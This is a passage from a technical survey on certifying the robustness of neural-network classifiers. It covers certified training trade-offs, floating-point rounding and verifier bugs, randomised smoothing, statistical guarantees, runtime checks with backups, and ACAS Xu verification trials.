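The CIFAR10 network misclassifies 9% of ordinary images after normal training, 21% after certified training at 2/255, and 46% after certified training at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks in the table are more accurate on ordinary images than their certifiably trained counterparts, and their accuracy under attack is higher than the counterparts' certified accuracy.

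De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same attacks on both. After certified training, the error under attack was up to 15 percentage points higher on CIFAR10 and up to 20 points higher on TinyImageNet, but on MNIST with maximum-norm balls, the best certified method had the lower error. In further experiments, the gap grew with the radius and was larger when inputs of different classes lay close together. They attribute both effects to unstable neurons.

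Their study covers only the older methods, and newer ones have narrowed the gap. At a radius of 2/255, Melis and colleagues measured an accuracy under attack of 68.4% for AD-CERT and 72.4% for its teacher. On TinyImageNet the difference was two points. AD-CERT was almost one point ahead on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, but five points behind on CIFAR10 at 8/255.

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the share of images that are truly robust. For AD-CERT at 2/255, that share is between 65.1% and 68.4%. For its teacher, it could be anywhere from close to zero to 72.4%, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher is probably more robust, since adversarial training has withstood years of attacks, but nobody has proved this.

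### When to accept the cost

A rough calculation shows how often attacks would have to occur for certified training to reduce the total number of errors. Let a be the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and b the gain on attacked inputs. If a share q of inputs is under attack, certified training makes fewer errors when

q > a / (a + b).

If attacks always succeed against the normally trained network, then for CIFAR10 at 2/255, a is 12.1 points and b is at least 65.1 points, so the threshold is at most 16% of inputs. At 8/255, the threshold is about 51%. For MNIST at a radius of 0.1, certified training lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a point, and the threshold is about one input in 400.

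The formula counts all errors equally, which is rarely right for a safety function. If an error on an ordinary input only triggers a harmless stop, while an error under attack could kill someone, the second should count for much more, which lowers the threshold. If both errors are equally dangerous and attacks are rare, certified training makes the system less safe.

The calculation also leaves out adversarial training, which outperforms certified training on most measures. The main reason to choose certified training instead is the proof it provides, which is most valuable when a successful new attack would be catastrophic and the operator could not replace the module quickly. Certified training is also easier to justify for a simple task with few, clearly distinct classes and a small radius, where it tends to lose little accuracy.

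A second certified network would supply few of the certificates that the first one lacks. Mao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks with different certified training methods at a perturbation radius of 0.3. All six lacked a certificate for the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been close to zero.

Certified training can make a network either more or less robust to disturbances outside the ball. On MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption, Mao and colleagues found that it did much better than normal training on some kinds and much worse on others, including changes in brightness. An engineer whose module has to work at dusk should therefore test for brightness changes separately.

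Engineers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for certified accuracy. For each training method, Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings per benchmark and kept those that no other combination beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy. At 2/255, one SABR network had an ordinary accuracy of 82.0% and a certified accuracy of 64.1%. An MTL-IBP network had 79.9% and 64.5%. The SABR network would suit most safety functions better, because it makes about two fewer errors per 100 ordinary images and loses less than half a point of certified accuracy.

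## Checking that the proof holds for the software that runs

A verifier's dual bound of 0.05 does not yet prove anything about the module in service. The theorem behind the bound concerns exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation, both when the verifier computes the bound and when the module classifies an image. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* notes that the guarantees of Luna and other leading tools hold only "modulo floating-point rounding". The network may also have changed between verification and deployment, and the verifier may have bugs.

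### How rounding can reverse a result

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add up a bound with five terms:

1000 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 999.

The exact value of 1000 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 999 is −0.2, so the bound does not prove robustness. Working from left to right, the computer first gets 999.6, which it rounds to 1000. The same happens with the next two terms, and the last step gives 1000 − 999 = 1. Because this computed bound is positive, the verifier wrongly issues a certificate. If the computer subtracts 999 first, it gets 1, then 0.6, 0.2 and finally −0.2, which is correct.

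If all the signs are reversed and the sum is the module's margin at some input, the exact margin is 0.2, and a verifier with perfect arithmetic proves that it is positive. But a module that adds from left to right computes −1 and misclassifies the input. More accurate arithmetic in the verifier can't fix this, because the error is in the module's addition.

Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function x/(1 + |x|) never falls as x rises from zero, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that in single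 precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

### Verifiers tested on networks that depend on rounding

The order in which a deployed network adds numbers depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images it classifies at once. To test whether verifiers allow for this, Szász and colleagues added a hidden behaviour to an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained for robustness. The behaviour changes almost every answer, but only at a certain precision or with a certain order of additions. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics card processed them in batches of ten, and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

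A verifier that covers every environment should certify none of these networks' answers. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on 100 images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They tested β-CROWN in three configurations, so there were ten setups in total.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Did it appear in a real environment? | Configurations that missed it |
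|---|---|---|
| Precision | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | Yes, in 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | Yes, in 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | No | 10 of 10 |

The four configurations that passed the harder version were partly lucky, since nothing in their design guarantees a pass. The failures in the last row matter less, because the order that triggers the behaviour did not occur in any environment tested. The precision failures are more serious, because engineers often verify in double precision and deploy in single precision, and every verifier missed a network that behaves differently in the two.

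These networks show what a malicious supplier could hide. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) provides evidence on ordinary networks. Its certifier computes a sensitivity L, an upper bound on how much the margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance, and certifies an input if the margin is greater than Lε. The certifier uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors itself, but its proof assumes that the network doesn't round either.

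Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from this tool on three image classifiers. In single precision, the search found some, but only at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, it refuted no certificate for any test image. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger, with little loss of accuracy. The certifier could not detect the change, and the same search refuted 24 certificates on MNIST (0.25% of those issued), 204 on Fashion-MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR10 (7.9%).

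Rounding is therefore a small risk for a normally trained network of this size that runs in single precision and comes from a trusted source. The risk is larger if the weights come from someone else or the module runs in half precision, where Murray found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009. A bound of 0.05 is far larger than rounding errors in the sixth decimal place, but a reviewer should treat a bound of 0.0000003 as undecided because such errors could exceed it.

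### Conversion and quantisation

Most verifiers read a file that another program exported from the training software. George and colleagues describe how the export can change the network. Some exporters run the network once and record the operations, so the file omits any branch that run did not take. Others differ in how they pad the edges of an image or which axis of an array they treat as the batch. The result still looks like a valid network, and a verifier can prove something that is true of the exported network but false for the original. The file also leaves out implementation details that affect rounding, as Manino and colleagues point out for the ONNX format.

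Quantisation deliberately replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid, often with only 256 levels, so that the network runs faster and takes less memory. The linear classifier from the first section has weights (2, −1) and a worst-case margin of 1.5 − 3ε at the input (1, 0.5). Rounding its weights to a very coarse grid with a step of 0.6 changes them to (1.8, −1.2) and lowers the worst-case margin to 1.2 − 3ε. At a radius of ε = 0.45, the original classifier has a certificate with a bound of 0.15, but the quantised one has a worst-case margin of −0.15 and can be fooled.

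The remedy is to quantise first and then verify the quantised weights. Quantisation can also make rounding easier to handle if the module uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as integers with a fixed scale. Integer additions give the same result in any order as long as no total exceeds the largest storable number. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold for deployed networks, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

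### Bugs in verifiers

While developing their certifier, Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in an earlier one by Leino and colleagues. The first appears in a toy network with two weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest number that single precision can store at full accuracy. The earlier certifier computed a sensitivity of exactly zero for this network. Lε is then zero at every radius, so it certified every output against changes of any size.

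The second flaw came from a constant of 10⁻⁹ that the program added to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights were small, this constant made the computed sensitivity too low. On one MNIST network, the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The third flaw was that when all scores were equal, the program ignored every class tied with the winner and certified the output at any radius.

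The earlier program also had a design weakness. It estimated the sensitivity with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. Tobler and colleagues use a method that approaches the true value from above, so stopping early only makes the certificate more cautious.

Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows whether a difficult property holds. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this by training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept the 206 points that strong attacks failed to find.

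On this test, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs when splitting on neurons. All ten involved average pooling, which replaces each patch of an image with its mean. Both tools compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which was written as if neighbouring patches never overlap. The developers have since fixed this error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on networks with smooth activations or attention, possibly because of how it used the commercial solver Gurobi. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could run the attention networks.

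The pooling bug shows why agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence. An engineer who used α,β-CROWN to confirm a result from NeuralSAT would have repeated the mistake. A good record on such tests also covers only the types of layer they contain, so a module with an unusual layer needs its own test, such as a small network with the same layer and a known counterexample.

A counterexample very close to the boundary may also be valid on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues made the competition's verdicts repeatable by running every counterexample in one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a processor. An engineer should run each counterexample on the hardware that the module will use.

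### Outward rounding and safety margins

Outward rounding prevents rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic from producing a false certificate. When a bound falls between two storable numbers, the program rounds a lower bound down and an upper bound up. In the three-digit example, the running total goes from 1000 to 999, 998 and 997, and the final bound is −2, which is looser than the exact −0.2 but still valid. Outward rounding adds little computation because processors can round in either direction.

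Outward rounding guarantees a bound on the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that the bound also covers what the module computes if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as the module. If the order is unknown or changes from run to run, the bound may not cover the module's output. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, and show that sorting the numbers does not find it. The module is therefore much easier to verify if an engineer fixes the hardware, library version and batch size, and makes sure that the order never varies.

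Murray's alternative is to require more than a positive margin. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. This limit holds for any order of additions. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR10 image, n × u is about 0.00018. The program carries the error forward layer by layer, multiplying it by each layer's sensitivity and adding the new rounding errors. The input gets a certificate if, for every wrong class,

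computed margin − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input, and E₁ bounds it at any other point in the ball. Both are necessary because L describes only the exact network. The proof uses E₀ to relate the computed margin at the input to the exact one, L to relate that to the exact margin at the other point, and E₁ to relate that to the computed margin there.

The table shows certified accuracy for single-precision networks. For the last column, the program also runs the network in double precision and uses the measured differences to tighten the error limits.

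| Task | Euclidean radius | Rounding ignored | With safety margin | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Particle-physics data | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR10, where the inputs are large compared with the radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs. A network with the same layers as the CIFAR10 one lost less than a percentage point on handwritten characters in 62 classes. The method takes a few milliseconds per input and rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found earlier. In half precision, n × u is 1.5 for a CIFAR10 image, so the error limit is useless and the method certifies nothing.

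The limit on the module's rounding error does not depend on how one bounds the exact margin, so it can also account for rounding when the verifier uses a dual bound. If the verifier rounds J downwards, the condition becomes J − E₁ > 0. For a maximum-norm ball, E₁ must cover a Euclidean ball that contains it. Murray knows of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that accounts for the deployed network's rounding at this scale. ERAN's graphics-card version certified almost nothing in single precision on four of five image classifiers.

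### Verifying the deployed code

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that runs, including its number formats and mathematical functions. General software verifiers already do this for other programs written in C. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers already knew the right answer for each piece, for example because they had written the code to have that answer or had tried every possible input.

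On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh barely helped. The tools have improved over the years, though not steadily. For now, they can check individual components of a module at best.

### Why a dual solution is easy to check

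A large verifier is too complex to prove correct, but it can output evidence for each verdict, and a small program can check that evidence. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), this is worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and passing its check provides a strong guarantee.

Dual bounds meet the first condition well. Finding good multipliers may take thousands of optimisation steps, but checking them only requires evaluating a formula. In the worked example at a radius of 0.4, the multipliers against class 2 are 3/16 for x₁ ≥ 3/5, 29/16 for x₂ ≥ 1/10, and 1 for the upper edge of the triangle, which contributes −39/160. A checker confirms that they are non-negative and that the resulting coefficients match the network's weights. It then computes

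(3/16)(3/5) + (29/16)(1/10) − 39/160 = 1/20.

A checker that computes with fractions never has to round. It doesn't need to know how the verifier found the multipliers, and the verifier can round α because any value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

The checker must recompute the upper edge of each neuron's triangle rather than rely on the file, because a slightly wrong slope could cut off part of the true ReLU. That edge depends on the neuron's limits, so the checker must confirm every intermediate bound, starting from the first layer, and the file needs multipliers for those bounds too. If the verifier used branch and bound, the checker must also confirm that the cases together cover the whole ball.

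Proofs with many cases can become very large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), writing them takes a lot of memory and forces the verifier to switch off some of its optimisations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to shrink them that adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

The checker also has to be trustworthy. Marabou can produce proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that its original checker is part of Marabou. *PICID* (2025) reports that only one checker for such proofs has been formally proven correct, and that it works only for small networks. PICID instead makes Marabou write its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that existing checkers for other logic solvers can read.

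### Certifiers with machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, uses the proof assistant Lean to replay bounds from other tools. It reads a file containing neuron limits, linear bounds, α values and, optionally, a list of neurons fixed as active or inactive, then recalculates each step. For a linear classifier of small digit images at a radius of 0.02, it certified 318 of 360 test images, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image.

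On 30 harder properties of MNIST networks, TorchLean's own bounds proved 6, while an α-CROWN program outside Lean proved 13. The seven additional properties count as checked only once Lean has replayed their bounds. But the replay used the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean can't reason about. TorchLean includes an exact model of single precision that Lean can reason about, but it is slow. One step in training a controller took 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. The proof does not cover code for graphics cards.

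Tobler and colleagues proved the code of their certifier correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The one-time calculation of the sensitivity was slow because it used exact fractions, and took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR10 network. After that, each output took about 8 milliseconds. Their certifier's certified accuracy was only 0.01 percentage points lower than the unverified program's on MNIST and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR10.

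Murray cut the 19 hours to about 20 seconds by using double precision and tracking the rounding error. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The proof also assumes that the module follows the standard rules for very small numbers, whereas some software, including TensorFlow in single precision, replaces such numbers with zero. Murray's theorem accounts for the module's rounding, which the theorem of Tobler and colleagues ignores, but their code is verified. Both tools handle only simple networks of fully connected layers.

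### A checklist for someone handed a certificate

A reviewer who can't confirm one of these points should treat the input as undecided.

| Item | What to confirm |
|---|---|
| Network file | The certificate identifies one exact file, for example by a cryptographic hash. Its weights are the ones in service, after any quantisation. |
| Preprocessing | Resizing, scaling and filtering are part of the verified network, or the ball allows for them. Raw test images get nearly identical scores from the verified file and the deployed module. |
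| Region | The certificate states the norm, the radius, the units and any limits on pixel values. The original image lies inside the region. |
| Multipliers | The supplier has stored the multipliers for every wrong class and every intermediate bound, and a list of cases if the verifier split the problem. No neuron's limits come from sampling. |
| Arithmetic | The certificate states how the verifier rounds, and the precision, hardware, library version and batch size of the module. Each bound is greater than a calculated limit on the rounding error. |
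| Tool version | The exact version and settings are on record, and no bug reported since then affects the result. The tool has passed tests on false properties with the same types of layer. |
| Independent check | A second program has recomputed the bounds from the stored multipliers without using the verifier's own library. If that program has a formal proof, the reviewer knows which assumptions the proof makes. |

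## What to do when no proof can be computed

For a large network, the dual bound may stay negative however an engineer tries to tighten it, or the verifier may run out of time or memory. The engineer can then accept a statistical guarantee, try to certify each input during operation and send those that fail to a backup system, or replace the network with a smaller one.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before that answer can change. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer is the same everywhere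 within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works by finding the worst network with these probabilities, which has a flat boundary between the two classes, at right angles to the change in the input. For that network, moving the input by a distance d lowers p_A from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which is 0.61 at d = 0.5 and reaches 0.5 at d = 0.64. For every other network with the same initial probabilities, p_A stays at least as high. The proof assumes nothing about layers or weights, so it applies to networks of any size and design. For the linear classifier with margin 2x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 0.5), noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 91% of copies correctly classified. The formula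 then gives R = 0.67, the exact radius from the first section.

Nobody can compute p_A, the probability that a deep network gives its most likely answer under random noise, exactly. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the class, then 100,000 more to get a lower limit on p_A, and count all other answers as the runner-up. They allow at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. At that rate, a camera that delivers ten images per second could produce up to 36 wrong certificates per hour on average. A stricter limit reduces the certified radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree, the largest certifiable radius is 3.8σ at an error chance of 0.1% and 3.5σ at one in a billion, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

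The certificate covers only the vote, so a company that certifies the smoothed module and then deploys the original network to save time has no certificate for what it runs. Voting on an ImageNet photograph with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds on a graphics card, but the vote was too close to give an answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 photographs at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that treating the network as linear near each input makes certification nearly ten times faster.

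Noise also makes images harder to classify. Recent methods therefore use a diffusion model, a network trained to clean noisy images, to remove most of the noise before classifying each copy. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing in 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) |
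| Noise level chosen for each image | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) | 17.0% (74.0%) |
| Classifier trained on the diffusion model's worst errors | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) |

The last row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). Its diffusion model and classifier together have about 640 million parameters, far more than any network with a complete proof. The 74% comes from a test on only 100 photographs, so it is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

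The middle row comes from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which addresses a weakness of using one noise level for every image. On CIFAR10, σ = 0.25 gave an ordinary accuracy of 86.6% but no certificates at a radius of 1.0, because 10,000 copies can't certify a radius beyond 3.2σ, or 0.8. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 19.3%, but ordinary accuracy dropped to 48.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. That choice also needs a certificate, so the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and their error probabilities add up. A certificate takes 23 seconds instead of 14.

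These radii are smaller than they look. A radius of 1.0 allows one colour value to change across its full range, or 1,000 values to change by 8/255 each. But if all 150,528 values of a photograph change together, each can move by only 0.66/255. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) concludes that smoothing still certifies only small attacks. Smoothing suits a large network facing changes of limited Euclidean size, but it is a poor choice for noise across the whole image. It can also beat the dual bound on small networks. With the same network design, Cohen and colleagues certified more CIFAR10 images than Wong and colleagues' dual method did at all but the smallest radii.

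### Estimating the failure rate inside a ball

A weaker guarantee covers random changes to the input. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) estimate how often a random point in the ball makes a network fail. They draw random points, record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class at each point, and fit a normal curve to these scores. In one example, the scores of 10,000 points had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. If a failure is a wrong answer with confidence above 0.6, which is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, the estimated chance that a random point causes no failure is about 96%. Wrong answers with lower confidence don't count, on the assumption that the system would warn its operator.

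The curve makes it possible to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but only if the scores follow it. The scores followed it for only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. For the others, Levy and Katz apply a mathematical transformation to the scores, and the method gives no result if the transformed scores also fail the test for normality. Passing that test doesn't prove that the far end of the curve is right. A sample of 10,000 almost never contains a point more than five standard deviations above the mean, and a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to six.

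*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compared RoMA with an exact count on networks small enough for the count to finish within 24 hours. RoMA's estimates were never off by more than 1%. That is accurate enough to compare two networks, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the estimate from single images to classes by averaging over 100 images of each class. On a CIFAR10 network, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. Levy and colleagues call the differences between classes significant, but their error tolerance was 5%, more than ten times the largest difference.

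*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) builds a certification scheme on these tools. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances. The developer then samples the module, without access to its weights, and gets a certificate if the upper bound on the failure rate is below the acceptable probability. It is sensible to separate setting the limit from testing against it, since how much risk to accept is not an engineering question. However, the paper takes its example limit from aviation, 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, and compares it with a failure rate per input. At ten images per second, or 36,000 per hour, the limit per image has to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ if a single wrong answer counts as a failure.

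Even for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per image, the proposed formula, Hoeffding's inequality, requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples for 99% confidence. A thousand machines that each classify 10,000 images per second would need 7,300 years to process them. The formula for failure-free tests from the second section is much better suited to rare events. It requires 4.6 billion samples without a failure, which the same machines could process in eight minutes. The remaining obstacle is collecting that many independent images that represent real operation.

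None of this protects against an opponent, and Levy and Perl don't claim that it does. Suppose the linear classifier from the second section, with 3,072 inputs of equal weight w, has a margin of 600εw. Random changes of size ε make it fail less than once in 10²⁵ tries, so it would pass any statistical test. An opponent would still succeed every time by choosing the harmful points, which make up a tiny share of the ball.

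### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use a set of calibration inputs to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on new inputs from the same source below a chosen limit, on average. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a conformal method to replace most of the computation in smoothing. Its quick test needs one noisy copy of the input and could, for example, approve an answer if the network's confidence exceeds the threshold. The paper calibrates the threshold so that the test approves an answer that an opponent has changed for at most 5% of future inputs. The table gives the results on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.14.

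| Method | Share of images approved | Runs of the network per image | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | Each image, apart from a small chance of error |
| Quick test alone | 56.1% | 51 | The average over images |
| Quick test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | The average over images |

Unlike RoMA's estimate, this guarantee holds against an opponent who picks the worst change within the ball, but only if the original inputs arrive at random. If 5% of the images show stop signs, the test could approve a changed answer for all of them and stay within its limit. The guarantee therefore does not cover an opponent who chooses which sign to attack. A much lower limit is impractical because the calibration formula adds one assumed failure to those it counts, so a limit of one in a billion requires at least a billion calibration inputs.

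### Certifying inputs in operation

Some networks have a useful dual bound for most inputs but not all. Under Corollary 2 in Wong and Kolter's paper, the program raises an alarm unless the bound J is positive for every class other than the predicted one. As the first section explained, an input that passes this check cannot be an adversarial example of size up to ε.

The price is false alarms. The published error rates don't give the alarm rate directly, because a misclassified image may or may not have a certificate for its wrong answer, but they do limit it. For the networks that Wong and Kolter trained on the dual bound:

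| Task | Radius | Ordinary error | Guaranteed ceiling on the error | Unaltered inputs that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 1.80% | 5.82% | 4.0–5.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 21.73% | 34.53% | 12.8–34.5% |
| Human activity from sensor data | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.90% | 14.1–21.9% |
| House numbers | 0.01 | 20.38% | 40.67% | 20.3–40.7% |

The upper ends of the ranges are more likely, since misclassified digits tended to lie close to a class boundary. For the normally trained MNIST network, the check would raise an alarm on at least 98.9% of images, which makes it useless for that network.

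At ten images per second, an alarm rate of 5% means 30 alarms a minute, and no driver could take over that often. Because a traffic sign stays in view for several seconds, the system can skip images that raise an alarm and wait for one that doesn't. It could call the backup only after three alarms in a row. If alarms were independent, that would happen about 4.5 times an hour. But neighbouring video frames look alike, so real alarms come in runs, and engineers have to measure the length of those runs on recorded drives.

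An opponent can also cause alarms on purpose. For the linear classifier with a worst-case margin of 1.5 − 3ε, the original input is certified at any radius below 0.5. An opponent who moves the input by ε uses up 3ε of the margin, and the check then subtracts another 3ε. The moved input passes only if 1.5 − 6ε is positive, so ε must be below 0.25. In general, an input is safe from forced alarms only if its certified radius is at least twice the opponent's budget, so the usual certified accuracy at radius ε overstates how often the module will be available under attack.

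The check also has to finish before the next image arrives, which rules out branch and bound. Among the CIFAR10 networks that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos checked with CROWN alone, the best had certificates for 53.2% of images at a perturbation radius of 2/255, so the check would raise an alarm on up to 47% of images.

### A verified backup or a smaller module

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, list what can happen after an alarm: a simpler and more robust model answers, hand-written rules take over, the system stops, or a person decides. If a is the share of inputs handed over, the average accuracy is

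(1 − a) × accuracy of the module + a × accuracy of the backup.

Suppose the main module is right 98% of the time and the backup 80%. A smaller module that could replace both is right 92% of the time and has a certified accuracy of 85%. In normal service, the main module and its backup are together more accurate than the smaller module as long as fewer than a third of inputs raise an alarm. If an attack raises an alarm on every input, their accuracy falls to 80%, but the smaller module still gets at least 85% right against any attack within its certified radius. The one-third threshold is somewhat optimistic because the inputs that raise alarms tend to be the hard ones, so engineers should measure the backup's accuracy on those inputs.

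Lorenz and colleagues showed that someone who tampers with a module's training can later make certification fail on demand, while the module behaves normally in tests. The attack reduced the share of certified answers by up to 95 percentage points. The backup used when certification fails must therefore be able to handle every input. An app store that scans 10,000 apps a day for malware and sends 4% to human reviewers normally needs enough people for 400 reviews, but an attack could send them all 10,000.

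A fully verified backup is of little use unless something reliable decides when it takes over. A sound bound can decide this, but if the network is too large for a useful bound, the check will fail on almost every input and the backup will run almost all the time. The network's own confidence is not a safe substitute, because an attacker can make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. If one network chooses which of several others should answer, that choice needs its own certificate under Sun and colleagues' rule. A trigger is more dependable if it uses information that the network does not. For example, a conventional program can brake whenever radar shows an obstacle within stopping distance, regardless of the camera classifier's output.

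A backup suits a system that can quickly reach a safe state and stay there, as a train can by stopping. A smaller certified module is the better choice when no such state exists or when the system has to react faster than a person could, even though the module makes more ordinary errors. Engineers can recover some of the lost accuracy by narrowing the module's task, for example from naming every traffic sign to recognising only stop signs.

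## Trials in aircraft, vehicles, medicine and security

The most detailed published trials of certificates on components meant for real use come from aviation. Verifiers usually return a definite answer for networks with up to a few hundred physical inputs. For networks that take camera images as input, proofs are partial and depend on a model of the camera.

### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original logic was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five possible advisories are "clear of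 conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties that cover whole regions of physical situations instead of small balls around test inputs.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
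| 1: The score for "clear" stays below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower (a low score is good) | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2: "Clear" is never the worst-rated answer in similar situations | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3 and 4: Never "clear" in specified situations with the other aircraft directly ahead | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: Consistent advice in one region each | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
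| 7: Never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8: Only "clear" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned property 2 and turned out to show acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

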